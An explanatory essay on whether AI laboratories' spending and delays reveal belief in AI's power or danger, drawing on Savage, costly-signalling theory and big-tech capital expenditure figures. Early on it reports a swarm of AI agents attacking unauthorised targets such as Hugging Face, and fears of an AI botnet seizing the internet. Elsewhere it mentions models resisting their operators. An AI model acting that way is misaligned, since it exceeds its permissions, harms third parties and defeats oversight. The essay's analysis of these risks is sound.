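# Belief in AI's power and belief in AI's danger: what the behaviour of states and laboratories shows

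## The two beliefs and the dispute over what AI developers really think

A revealed belief is one that an observer infers from what people do rather than what they say. The idea is useful in artificial intelligence because the words and actions of governments and companies often seem to conflict. The mismatch is clearest at the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders warn that the technology could end in catastrophe, yet they keep building it, faster and with more money.

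The clearest examples are from 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Within a day the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI laboratory and xAI had agreed with him.

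Two months later Anthropic went public, raising a record US$81.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*. Private sales of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total above $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely. OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The companies are raising money for capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, cites a projection that AI capital expenditure will reach as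 much as 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027.

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both published new warnings. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic announced that it was holding back the general release of new advanced models and had moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, had already asked what such a warning can mean when it comes from people competing to make the technology stronger.

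### Power, danger and danger from a rival

"They believe in AI" can mean two things. Belief in power is the belief that AI will greatly change the economy, science or the balance of military strength. Belief in danger is the belief that AI has a serious chance of causing a catastrophe that would also harm the people who build or own it.

The last clause of that definition limits danger to catastrophes that would reach the builders themselves, including the chief executive's own household. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them, qualifies if it goes badly enough. So does a pandemic that someone engineers with an AI system's help. Biased hiring software and faked images do not qualify, however much damage they do, because the builders can expect other people to bear the harm. Amodei lists loss of control, cyberattacks,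 bioterrorism and economic disruption together as risks of AI, but only some of these are dangers in this narrow sense.

What counts as a "serious" chance is a matter of judgement. Amodei has put the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, cite both figures in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their book. They compare the figures with the standard for bridges, where engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

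Danger from a rival is a different fear, of what an opponent would do with powerful AI. A general who expects AI to decide the next war has good reason to fear the other side getting it first, even if he trusts his own systems completely. Danger from a rival therefore follows from belief in power and doesn't require belief in danger. People describe both fears as "AI is dangerous", though fear of a rival is a reason to hurry and fear of AI itself is a reason to take care. President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown with the remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The remark expresses belief in power and, with it, danger from a rival, but it doesn't show whether Trump thinks American AI could turn on Americans.

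One person can hold all of these views at once. Amodei thinks that building too fast is reckless and that not building may put AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he therefore wants to pair a slowdown with restrictions on advanced chip sales to China, so that Beijing cannot use the slowdown to overtake the United States and its allies.

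### Four combinations

Neither belief entails the other, so there are four positions to take.

Amodei and Altman say they hold both beliefs. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he also fears that humans could lose control of it. He gives the technology's power as the reason for both.

David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's "AI czar", is an example of someone who believes in AI's power but not its danger. In an interview in September he said that fears of AI harming people were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). He also warned that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused, which makes little sense as a warning unless AI matters a great deal.

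People who hold neither belief think the industry has oversold its product, but they may still care intensely about AI. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe a severe critic of this kind, the stereotypical "AI ethics" researcher, who thinks the excitement about recent systems is unjustified, gives runaway AI a negligible probability, and worries about discrimination and the treatment of workers. They stress that this stereotype is a caricature.

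The remaining combination is to believe that AI is dangerous but not powerful. An engineer might think that today's AI is brittle pattern-matching that will never transform an economy or win a war, and then learn that a nuclear-armed state has wired such a system into its early-warning network. She may now see a serious chance of catastrophe because she thinks the system is bad at its job and the officers trust it too much, and a more capable system would worry her less.

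These positions are simplifications. Bristow and colleagues list many questions on which people disagree, and a person's answer to one doesn't determine their answer to another. The questions include whether AI will soon do most economically useful work and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. The dispute over what developers really think begins with the second question.

### The warnings as marketing, or as a bid for rules that shut out competitors

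Alexander (2026) describes three versions of the cynical reading in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and rejects them all. The first holds that warnings of danger are advertising, because they imply that software capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The second holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are happening now. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. On this view, the warnings support the argument that perhaps only a few well-connected companies should be allowed to make such a hazardous product.

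*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making, makes a detailed case for the distraction version. It begins with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and chose to answer damaging evidence by asking for more research. AI executives, Kayser-Bril argues, instead flood the debate with future risks. His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. Lawmakers were then working on discrimination, information pollution and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President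 of the European Commission, was repeating the wording of an open letter from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and praising the industry's voluntary rules. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril thinks a conspiracy unlikely and supposes that the executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

Sacks comes to a similar conclusion from the other end of politics. In a post the day after Amodei's September essay, he told the laboratories to go ahead and slow down, since nobody was stopping them, and called their request for government involvement another bid for regulatory capture (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). The argument has some force. A laboratory that feared its next model could stop training it without a law. If it asks instead for rules that bind everyone, an observer may suspect that it wants them because they would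 restrain its competitors. Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, to a system of official approvals (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left that month warning that AI could kill all of humanity (Hallas 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

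People can suspect that a developer's warnings serve its own interests without thinking it is lying. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow, and that it was preparing to list its shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market for its products. A slowdown that applies to everyone hurts the leader least. Commentators in China saw the same self-interest at the national level. The state newspaper Global Times, in a passage that Alberto quotes, called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and keep an American monopoly.

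### The warnings as sincere

Alexander answers the cynics with two main pieces of evidence. Independent experts say the same things. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their part in inventing deep learning, both turned to public warning in 2023; Hinton left Google to do it and put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. Over half of the mostly academic researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. (The third winner of that award, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried, so money and alarm do not always go together.)

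His other evidence comes from Amodei's biography. In October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry, Amodei was debating with Yudkowsky and others the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. The same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that laboratories form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. The 2017 plan is much like the one Amodei published nine years later, and he backed it before he had any Anthropic shares to promote.

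Altman has a similar record, though a less consistent one. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but when he listed his concerns to Congress in 2023, he left that threat out. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, as an example of executives being two-faced. The omission also fits poorly with the idea that he raises the risk of extinction to win favourable rules, because Congress is where he would have raised it. Yudkowsky and Soares insist in any case that executives' motives cannot settle whether AI is dangerous, and that one has to look at the technology to answer that question.

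Yudkowsky and Soares have their own doubts about sincerity, because what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can differ. They suspect that some leaders accept the arguments for AI's danger in the abstract but have never really pictured the outcome, which would explain how a chief executive can quote a 25 per cent chance of disaster with a smile. *If Anyone Builds It* presents this as a guess about psychology. If the guess is right, such a leader is not lying, but his warnings are a poor guide to what he will do.

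### Both beliefs, with little hope in stopping alone

A sincere belief that AI is dangerous does not by itself explain why developers keep building it. Sacks told CBS News that it "doesn't make sense" to run a frontier AI company while thinking that frontier AI will end humanity, and that Amodei should explain how to make it safe or step aside. Asianet Newsable reported the exchange in *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

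Developers usually reply that one company's abstention would change little. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who formerly worked on investment security at the US Treasury, thinks that the laboratories see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather that all slowed down than that all raced. But each does better commercially by racing, whatever the others do, so all of them race unless something assures each that the rest will hold back. Martin also finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a feeling that if someone can invent the technology, someone will. Musk, who once called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", said in 2025 that it was happening whether or not he took part, and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant". The same reasoning applies to a single employee. If she resigns from OpenAI, the work continues there or at Google, and she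 has given up a very large salary.

Amodei's own version is less fatalistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states would build AI first. But he thinks Anthropic's choices can influence other companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims those companies then take much more interest in it. On his account, Anthropic would achieve little by stopping alone but can achieve something by building carefully, and it can achieve more from the front of the field, which is a reason to stay there. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up everyone else. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

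The limits in Amodei's September plan follow this logic. Anthropic committed unilaterally to admit outside evaluators, but limits on the rate of progress depend on other companies and governments. Yudkowsky and Soares find the argument from China suspiciously convenient. They say nobody made it when OpenAI began, and that someone who truly dreaded both outcomes would at least have raised the idea of a treaty. They were describing the situation in mid-2025. Amodei's 2026 plan does include coordination with authoritarian governments, as its last and hardest step.

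### The spending as fear of being left behind

Another explanation for the spending requires neither belief. A company may invest heavily in AI because its competitors are doing so and it fears being left behind. Suppose its board thinks that AI will probably disappoint. If the company invests and AI fails, it loses money along with its rivals, and few shareholders will single it out. If it holds back and AI succeeds, it may lose its customers for good. A modest chance of success is therefore enough to justify the spending, even if the directors have no view on whether AI will remake the economy or endanger human life.

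Something close to this motive appears in Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, which describes an industry "in the middle of a gold rush" where companies hesitate to limit their models "for fear of losing ground to competitors". It compares them to Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The article takes the safety worries seriously, so it does not go as far as claiming that the spending reflects neither belief. The mood of investors gives that claim some support. WGCU reported that they had swung between enthusiasm for a revolutionary technology and worry that nothing would justify the sums, and that the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11 per cent since early October. Investors nevertheless bought Anthropic's shares at a record pace.

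## When a choice can tell the two beliefs apart

An observer can't tell from the purchase alone whether a company bought chips because it expects AI to transform the economy or because its competitors bought them. To infer the belief, the observer has to make assumptions about the other factors in the decision.

A choice depends on at least four things: what the decision-maker believes, what she cares about, what she can do, and what effect she expects the choice to have. Suppose a laboratory delays training its next model. Its executives may fear the model. They may have too few chips to start on time, whatever they believe. They may care more about this year's losses than about next year's lead. Or they may have no special fear of this model but hope that their delay will persuade competitors to slow down too. Any of these would explain the delay, so an observer can't tell from the delay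 alone which is true.

### From bets to beliefs

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage used bets to work out when choices determine a person's beliefs. If someone chooses a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow over one that pays $100 if it stays dry, she thinks rain is more likely. Savage proved that when a person's preferences over all such options obey certain rules of consistency, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, together with a scale of utility, which measures how much she values each outcome. She behaves as if she multiplied the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, added up the products and picked the option with the highest total.

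The inference from the rain ticket works only if $100 is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. The economist Robert Aumann made this point in a letter to Savage in 1971. He imagined a man whose wife has an even chance of surviving an operation. The man can bet $100 on her survival or on the toss of a coin. He bets on her survival, though he thinks the two events equally likely, because the money would mean little to him without her. Anyone who applied Savage's method to his choice would conclude that he thought she would probably survive.

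Economists call preferences like his state-dependent, because the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which it arrives. Such preferences can make people's bets a misleading guide to their beliefs. Anna, for example, puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent but expects money to be worth only a tenth as much afterwards. Ben puts the chance at 2.4 per cent and expects money to keep its value. For Anna, a dollar that arrives after the catastrophe counts for 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and a dollar that arrives without one counts for 0.8, a ratio of 1 to 40. For Ben, the numbers are 0.024 and 0.976, also a ratio of about 1 to 40. Anna and Ben will therefore accept and refuse almost all the same bets, although Anna thinks the catastrophe about eight times as likely.

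The same trick works in general. Suppose a person ranks acts by the sum of P(s) × U(a, s) over all states, where P(s) is the probability of state s and U(a, s) is the value of act a in that state. If we multiply each probability by some positive number w(s), divide the matching value by the same w(s), and rescale the new probabilities to add up to one, the ranking stays the same but the probabilities change. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane pointed out in a 1990 paper on state-dependent utilities that a theorem like Savage's gives a single set of probabilities only after someone has decided which outcomes count as equally good in every state. They gave the example of a person choosing among sums in two currencies when the exchange rate is uncertain. The probabilities an analyst derives from her choices depend on which currency the analyst treats as having the same value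 in every state.

One way to separate belief from preference is to ask people about hypothetical choices. Schmeidler and colleagues (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, set out axioms for deriving both probabilities and utilities even when preferences depend on the state. The axioms also require a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have under hypothetical probabilities. One could ask the husband in Aumann's example how he would bet if the surgeons gave his wife a 90 per cent chance of survival, and then how he would bet at 10 per cent. Because the question fixes the probabilities, his answers show only how much he values money with her and without her. An observer could then infer his actual belief from his actual bet.

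This helps little with a government or a laboratory, because nobody can watch a defence ministry choose under probabilities it does not hold. An observer would have to ask the ministry what it would choose, and the answer would be a statement, the kind of evidence the study of revealed belief was supposed to replace.

### Why danger is harder to read than power

If AI becomes as useful as its owners hope, their stakes in laboratories or chip makers will make them rich, and they will be alive to benefit. Buying such a stake is therefore a bet in Savage's sense, and an observer can learn something from it about the buyer's belief in AI's power.

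Extinction offers no such bet. A ticket that pays $100 if everyone dies is worth nothing to someone who puts the chance at one in a million, and nothing to someone who puts it at one in two. Money has no value after the event, so its value multiplied by the probability is zero whatever the probability. An investor who holds both beliefs will plan for the futures in which there is still an economy, and in those futures she wants to own AI. Her portfolio may look just like that of an investor who has never worried about AI at all. (Borrowing is a partial exception, because the borrower has the money before the catastrophe, so a widespread fear of extinction might show in interest rates.)

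Most of the loss also falls on other people. A household of four is one two-billionth of humanity, so a chief executive who weighed only the harm to her own family would ignore almost all of the harm. Economists call the harm to others an externality. She might accept some risk to her own life in return for enormous wealth and influence, so taking that risk would not show that she thought it was small.

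Economists have the same trouble with ordinary risks when they try to infer the value people place on their own lives from the extra pay in hazardous jobs. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why the results are hard to interpret. Hazardous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways, so the extra pay may compensate for something else. The people who take hazardous jobs have unusual preferences. Most people also judge small changes in the risk of death badly, and some leave their seat belts undone while believing that life is priceless. Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore hold that watching what people choose is not automatically better than asking them what they want. Their examples involve large numbers of workers and familiar dangers, so inferring what one chief executive believes about an unprecedented catastrophe deserves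 more doubt.

Someone who believes AI is dangerous may also compete because she thinks her own restraint would be useless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a delay costs $1 billion and that two executives each consider a catastrophe as bad as losing $500 billion. Delaying is worthwhile to them only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. The first executive puts the chance at 25 per cent but carries on, because she expects rivals to build the same system anyway and thinks her delay would lower the chance by only 0.1 points. The second puts the chance at 1 per cent and is far less afraid, but she stops because she thinks her own model is the main hazard and expects a delay to halve the risk. David Sacks's complaint that it makes no sense to both fear frontier AI and build it holds only if abstaining would lower the risk.

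### Holding belief in power fixed

An observer can tell the two beliefs apart through discriminating behaviour, an act much more likely from someone who holds both beliefs than from someone who believes only in AI's power. An act can discriminate only if its value depends on AI's danger as well as its power. If two people expect exactly the same from AI in business, science and war, but only one also sees a serious chance of catastrophe, the act must look better to one of them than to the other.

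Building a data centre doesn't show whether someone believes only that AI is powerful or also that it is dangerous in itself. People with either view want the computing power, though the worried ones may want it slightly less. Keeping advanced chips from a rival state usually doesn't distinguish them either, because anyone who believes AI is powerful will see danger in a rival having it. Paying for equipment that can cut off a model that resists its operators is better evidence of worry. The money is wasted unless such a model is possible, so the two groups would disagree about spending it, although a worried person would also have to think the equipment would work.

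Holding belief in AI's power fixed matters because the two beliefs tend to go together. Amodei bases both his hopes and his fears on the technology's power. If that is typical, the firms that spend most on AI may also contain the most frightened people. Even if spending and fear rose together across the industry, an observer could still learn nothing about fear from the spending, since belief in power would explain both.

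### Costly signals

Anyone can talk about danger, whether or not they believe in it. A costly signal is an act that gives evidence of a belief because someone without the belief would lose too much by copying it. The economist Michael Spence formalised the idea in 1973, and scholars of international relations have used it to explain how a state can convince an enemy that it will fight.

Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he separated signals, which an actor can easily send to announce its intentions, from indices, which are too difficult or too much a part of the actor to fake. A chief executive's essay on the risks of AI is a signal in this sense, while what her engineers do day to day, when they expect nobody to look, is closer to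 an index.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two kinds of costly signal. A leader sinks costs by spending money up front that she cannot recover, for example to mobilise troops. A leader ties her hands by doing something that will hurt her only if she breaks her word, typically making a public threat that voters would be angry to see her abandon. In the equilibria of Fearon's game, which are the patterns of play that neither side would gain by leaving, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs.

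Fearon's result that bluffing does not occur holds when a signal carries only one kind of cost. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that the state both pays for mobilisation whatever happens and raises its chance of winning a war by mobilising. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible in equilibrium, which makes it harder to infer beliefs from expensive acts. The same complication arises with AI, because an expensive safety measure often benefits the laboratory in some other way. A secure data centre, for instance, also protects trade secrets.

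Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in when the sender incurs them and in whether they depend on what she does later. Two other combinations are therefore possible. The laboratory examples below are invented.

| | The sender pays whatever she does later | The bill depends on what she does later |
|---|---|---|
| **The sender pays now** | Sunk costs: a laboratory pays outsiders to test a model | Reducible costs: it hands a deposit to a third party and gets it back if it keeps a promise |
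| **The sender pays later** | Instalment costs: it commits a share of its chips to safety research for years | Tied hands: it pledges in public to stop at a stated threshold, and loses trust if it does not |

Quek's example of instalment costs is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. Building it is a sunk cost, and the upkeep, which he estimates at about $260 million a year for a NATO base, comes in instalments. He notes that in many such commitments the sender can stop paying, so observers will discount the promise unless something else binds her to it. A laboratory's multi-year safety budget has the same weakness.

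In experiments, Quek found that all four kinds of cost could make a signal more credible when the cost was high. When the cost was low, only reducible costs made a signal more credible than one that cost nothing. These experiments measured what observers believed, and observers can be wrong. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, argues that people's own biases, and the interests and routines of the organisations they work for, affect which indicators they treat as credible evidence of an adversary's intentions. An investor, a regulator and a critic of the industry could therefore draw different conclusions from the same laboratory's decision to delay a model.

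### When paying proves nothing

Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could use costly signals to assure other countries that it would not threaten their survival with powerful AI. They study trust between rival states, not belief in catastrophe, but their model shows how an act with a high sunk cost can fail to distinguish two kinds of actor.

In the model, state A is on its way to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that A could get its way against any rival indefinitely. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. It first chooses how much to spend on a signal. State B sees the signal and either starts a preventive war, in which each side loses c, or waits. If B waits, A gets its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive A gains V from doing so, and a restrained A gains nothing.

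Suppose, for example, that V is 10 and c is 4. An aggressive state that sends no signal ends up in a war, with a payoff of −4. If it copies the restrained state's signal, which reduces its payoff by m, B waits and the aggressive state gets 10 − m. It will therefore copy the signal whenever m is less than 14. The restrained state signals only to avoid a war that would reduce its payoff by 4, so it will never send a signal with m above 4. The aggressive state will therefore copy any signal the restrained state is willing to send. Patell and Guest prove that the same holds for any values, because the aggressive state has more to gain from appearing harmless.

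When A ties its hands, it incurs the penalty m only if it exploits its advantage. If m is at least as large as V, even an aggressive state prefers to keep its word, so both kinds of state make the pledge and keep it. That protects B, but B never learns which kind of state A is. Similarly, a laboratory that accepts heavy penalties for unsafe conduct may behave well whether or not its executives believe AI is dangerous, so its behaviour may not reveal their beliefs. In the model, tying hands can reveal A's type only if the aggressive state both prefers war now to holding its advantage unused and faces a penalty that exceeds that state's gains from dominance by at least the cost of war.

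Patell and Guest add two difficulties that also apply to companies. The first is the power shift problem. Powerful AI could produce so much wealth that a sum painful to give up today would later seem trivial, so the size of a sacrifice has to be judged against the actor's prospects. The second is the type shift problem, which arises because leaders leave and change their minds. If a restrained state might turn aggressive before it gets its advantage, B will wait only if the chance of that is no more than the cost of war, c, divided by B's loss from domination. With a war cost of 4 and a loss of 20, the limit is one in five. Similarly, a careful act by a laboratory is evidence about the people who run it now.

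An AI company's choice may not be evidence of what its government believes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI companies' motives may differ from those of the state where they are headquartered. Outsiders do not always make this distinction. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

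### The price that separates

Caution improves the reputation of a laboratory that believes in AI's danger, and it also lowers a risk that the laboratory thinks is real. The restrained state in Patell and Guest's game gains only the improved reputation. This difference makes it possible to say when a delay would distinguish the two beliefs.

Let R be what any laboratory gains by looking careful, such as the goodwill of regulators, customers and recruits. Let K be what the laboratory loses by delaying. Let S be the value that a laboratory that believes in danger places on the added safety from the delay, which is the fall in the chance of catastrophe multiplied by how much the laboratory wants to avoid one. A laboratory that believes only in power will delay if R is greater than K, and one that holds both beliefs will delay if R + S is greater than K. The delay therefore shows which kind of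 laboratory it is when K lies between R and R + S.

If R is 3 and S is 4, the choice can tell the two beliefs apart only when the cost is between 3 and 7. At a cost of 5, the laboratory that believes only in power would lose 2 by delaying, and the one that also believes in danger would gain 2. At a cost of 2 both would delay, and at a cost of 8 neither would, so a laboratory that refuses to delay at 8 may still sincerely believe in danger. If the laboratory that believes in danger expects rivals to go ahead regardless, S shrinks towards zero, and so does the range of costs that separates the two.

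Competition can also keep K too high for people who mean well. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, makes this point about signals that a developer's work is good for society. Some signals require little change in behaviour, but others may be so expensive that even a well-intentioned company cannot send them and stay in business. Rosenstock also warns that a signal can lose its meaning once people know what it earns. If regulators begin to reward companies for publishing safety tests, and R rises above K, companies that care nothing for safety will publish them as well.

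### An example in numbers

Under Bayes' rule, an observer starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of the observed act if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. How strongly the act favours one hypothesis over another depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the act under the first divided by its probability under the second. If the ratio is 1, the act does not help to choose between them.

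The people who run an invented laboratory may hold neither belief, believe only in AI's power, or hold both beliefs. For simplicity, the example leaves out belief in danger alone, since few people who hold it would run a frontier laboratory. An observer initially gives the three hypotheses probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, respectively. She then sees the laboratory spend heavily on chips and data centres, and later delay a model.

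| | Neither belief | Power only | Both beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Chance of heavy spending | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| **After the spending** | **0.08** | **0.47** | **0.45** |
| Chance of a costly delay | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **After the spending and a costly delay** | **0.02** | **0.21** | **0.78** |
| Chance of a cheap or profitable delay | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
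| **After the spending and a cheap delay** | **0.07** | **0.41** | **0.52** |

The spending raises the probability that the laboratory's leaders believe in AI's power, with or without believing in its danger, from 0.80 to 0.92. The probability of "both" also rises, from 0.40 to 0.45, but only because "neither" has become less plausible. The likelihood ratio between "both" and "power only" is 0.85/0.9, or about 0.94, so the spending counts very slightly against belief in danger.

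The costly delay has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that the laboratory holds both beliefs to 0.78. The invented chance that a laboratory with both beliefs would delay is only 0.4, because many such laboratories would think it futile or too expensive. The evidence is still strong because laboratories without both beliefs would delay much less often. If the delay is cheap or profitable, perhaps because the model needs more work anyway, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and the probability reaches only 0.52.

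Many people who believe in the danger would carry on anyway, so the absence of a delay is weaker evidence than its presence. If the observer sees the heavy spending and then no costly delay, the estimate for "both" falls from 0.45 to 0.35. That drop is far from proof that the warnings are insincere.

The result depends heavily on the observer's starting estimates. A sceptic who begins at 0.7 for "power only" and 0.1 for "both", and accepts all the other figures, arrives at 0.34 for "both" after the spending and the costly delay. Her estimate for "both" has more than tripled, but she still thinks "power only" is the more likely explanation. More delays would move her further, but each counts in full only if it has a separate cause. If one public scandal led the laboratory to postpone two models, the two delays are in effect one piece of evidence.

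### Four questions to ask of an act

An announcement that requires no sacrifice is as easy for a laboratory that believes only in AI's power as for one that fears its own models. To tell the two apart, a choice must require a sacrifice that is large for the actor and borne by the people whose beliefs are in doubt. When a minister spends public money on a safety institute, taxpayers bear the expense, so the act is weaker evidence of his private fears than spending his own money would be.

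*Would it pay without the danger?* Some precautions make a better product. Customers want software that follows instructions and does not leak their data, so a company with no concern about loss of control would still work on both. A delay also pays for itself if it saves money, calms a regulator before a share sale or hides a technical failure. In these cases R exceeds K, and both kinds of laboratory would make the same choice.

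*Can outsiders check it?* An observer who cannot tell whether a delay was a large sacrifice or a small one has to average over the possibilities. In the example above, if she thinks the two equally likely, she should give "both" a probability of 0.62, compared with 0.78 if she could see that the sacrifice was large. Outsiders can see a new building or a withdrawn product, but it is difficult for them to confirm that someone has kept a promise not to do something. Patell and Guest note that to verify that a country has no undisclosed advanced AI systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of its computing power.

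*Does it bind the actor, or only its rivals?* A rule that holds back competitors is attractive to anyone who believes in AI's power, so supporting one is weak evidence of a belief in AI's danger. This is the basis of the charge of regulatory capture. Limits that bind everyone, including the company that asks for them, are harder to judge. Someone who fears AI but thinks that stopping alone is futile has good reason to ask for them, because they would restrain her competitors too. But they also suit a company that is already ahead, as Karpf pointed out about Anthropic. An observer therefore has to ask how much the company proposing the limits would give up under them, and whether it keeps to any of them before its competitors do.

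## Spending on computing power

Five American companies, Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, do most of the spending on the data centres and chips that AI needs. As listed companies, they have to publish what they spend. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the figures. Their combined capital expenditure was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 came to about $755 billion, or 2.4 per cent of American GDP. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 per cent of GDP in the late 1990s.

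The plans have grown since. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tallied the results that the companies published at the end of October and put the 2026 plans of four of them, excluding Oracle, at $720 billion to $740 billion. Wachter and Wachter had $690 billion for the same four. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but it blamed suppliers for delivering capacity late.

| Capital expenditure, $ billion | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, forecast by June | 2026, forecast in October | 2027, estimate |
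|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | – | 105 |
| **All five** | **155** | **381** | **755** | – | **1,090** |

No company has given a formal forecast for 2027. Wachter and Wachter built the last column from contracts, leases and other commitments in the companies' filings. Bank of America estimates as much as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

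Fitzgerald calculates that the four firms' free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. It was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter. LaC News24 reports that the five companies also issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. The managers presumably expect something in return for giving up this much cash and taking on this much debt.

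### The gain that would justify the spending

Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works at the investment firm Point72. They ask what level of productivity managers must expect from AI for this spending to pay for itself.

A company gains from one more dollar of equipment as long as that dollar earns more in a year than it costs to keep. Wachter and Wachter put the return investors want from a business as risky as AI at 15 per cent a year. Equipment that lasts about four years also loses value at 25 per cent a year. Each dollar therefore has to earn at least 40 cents a year.

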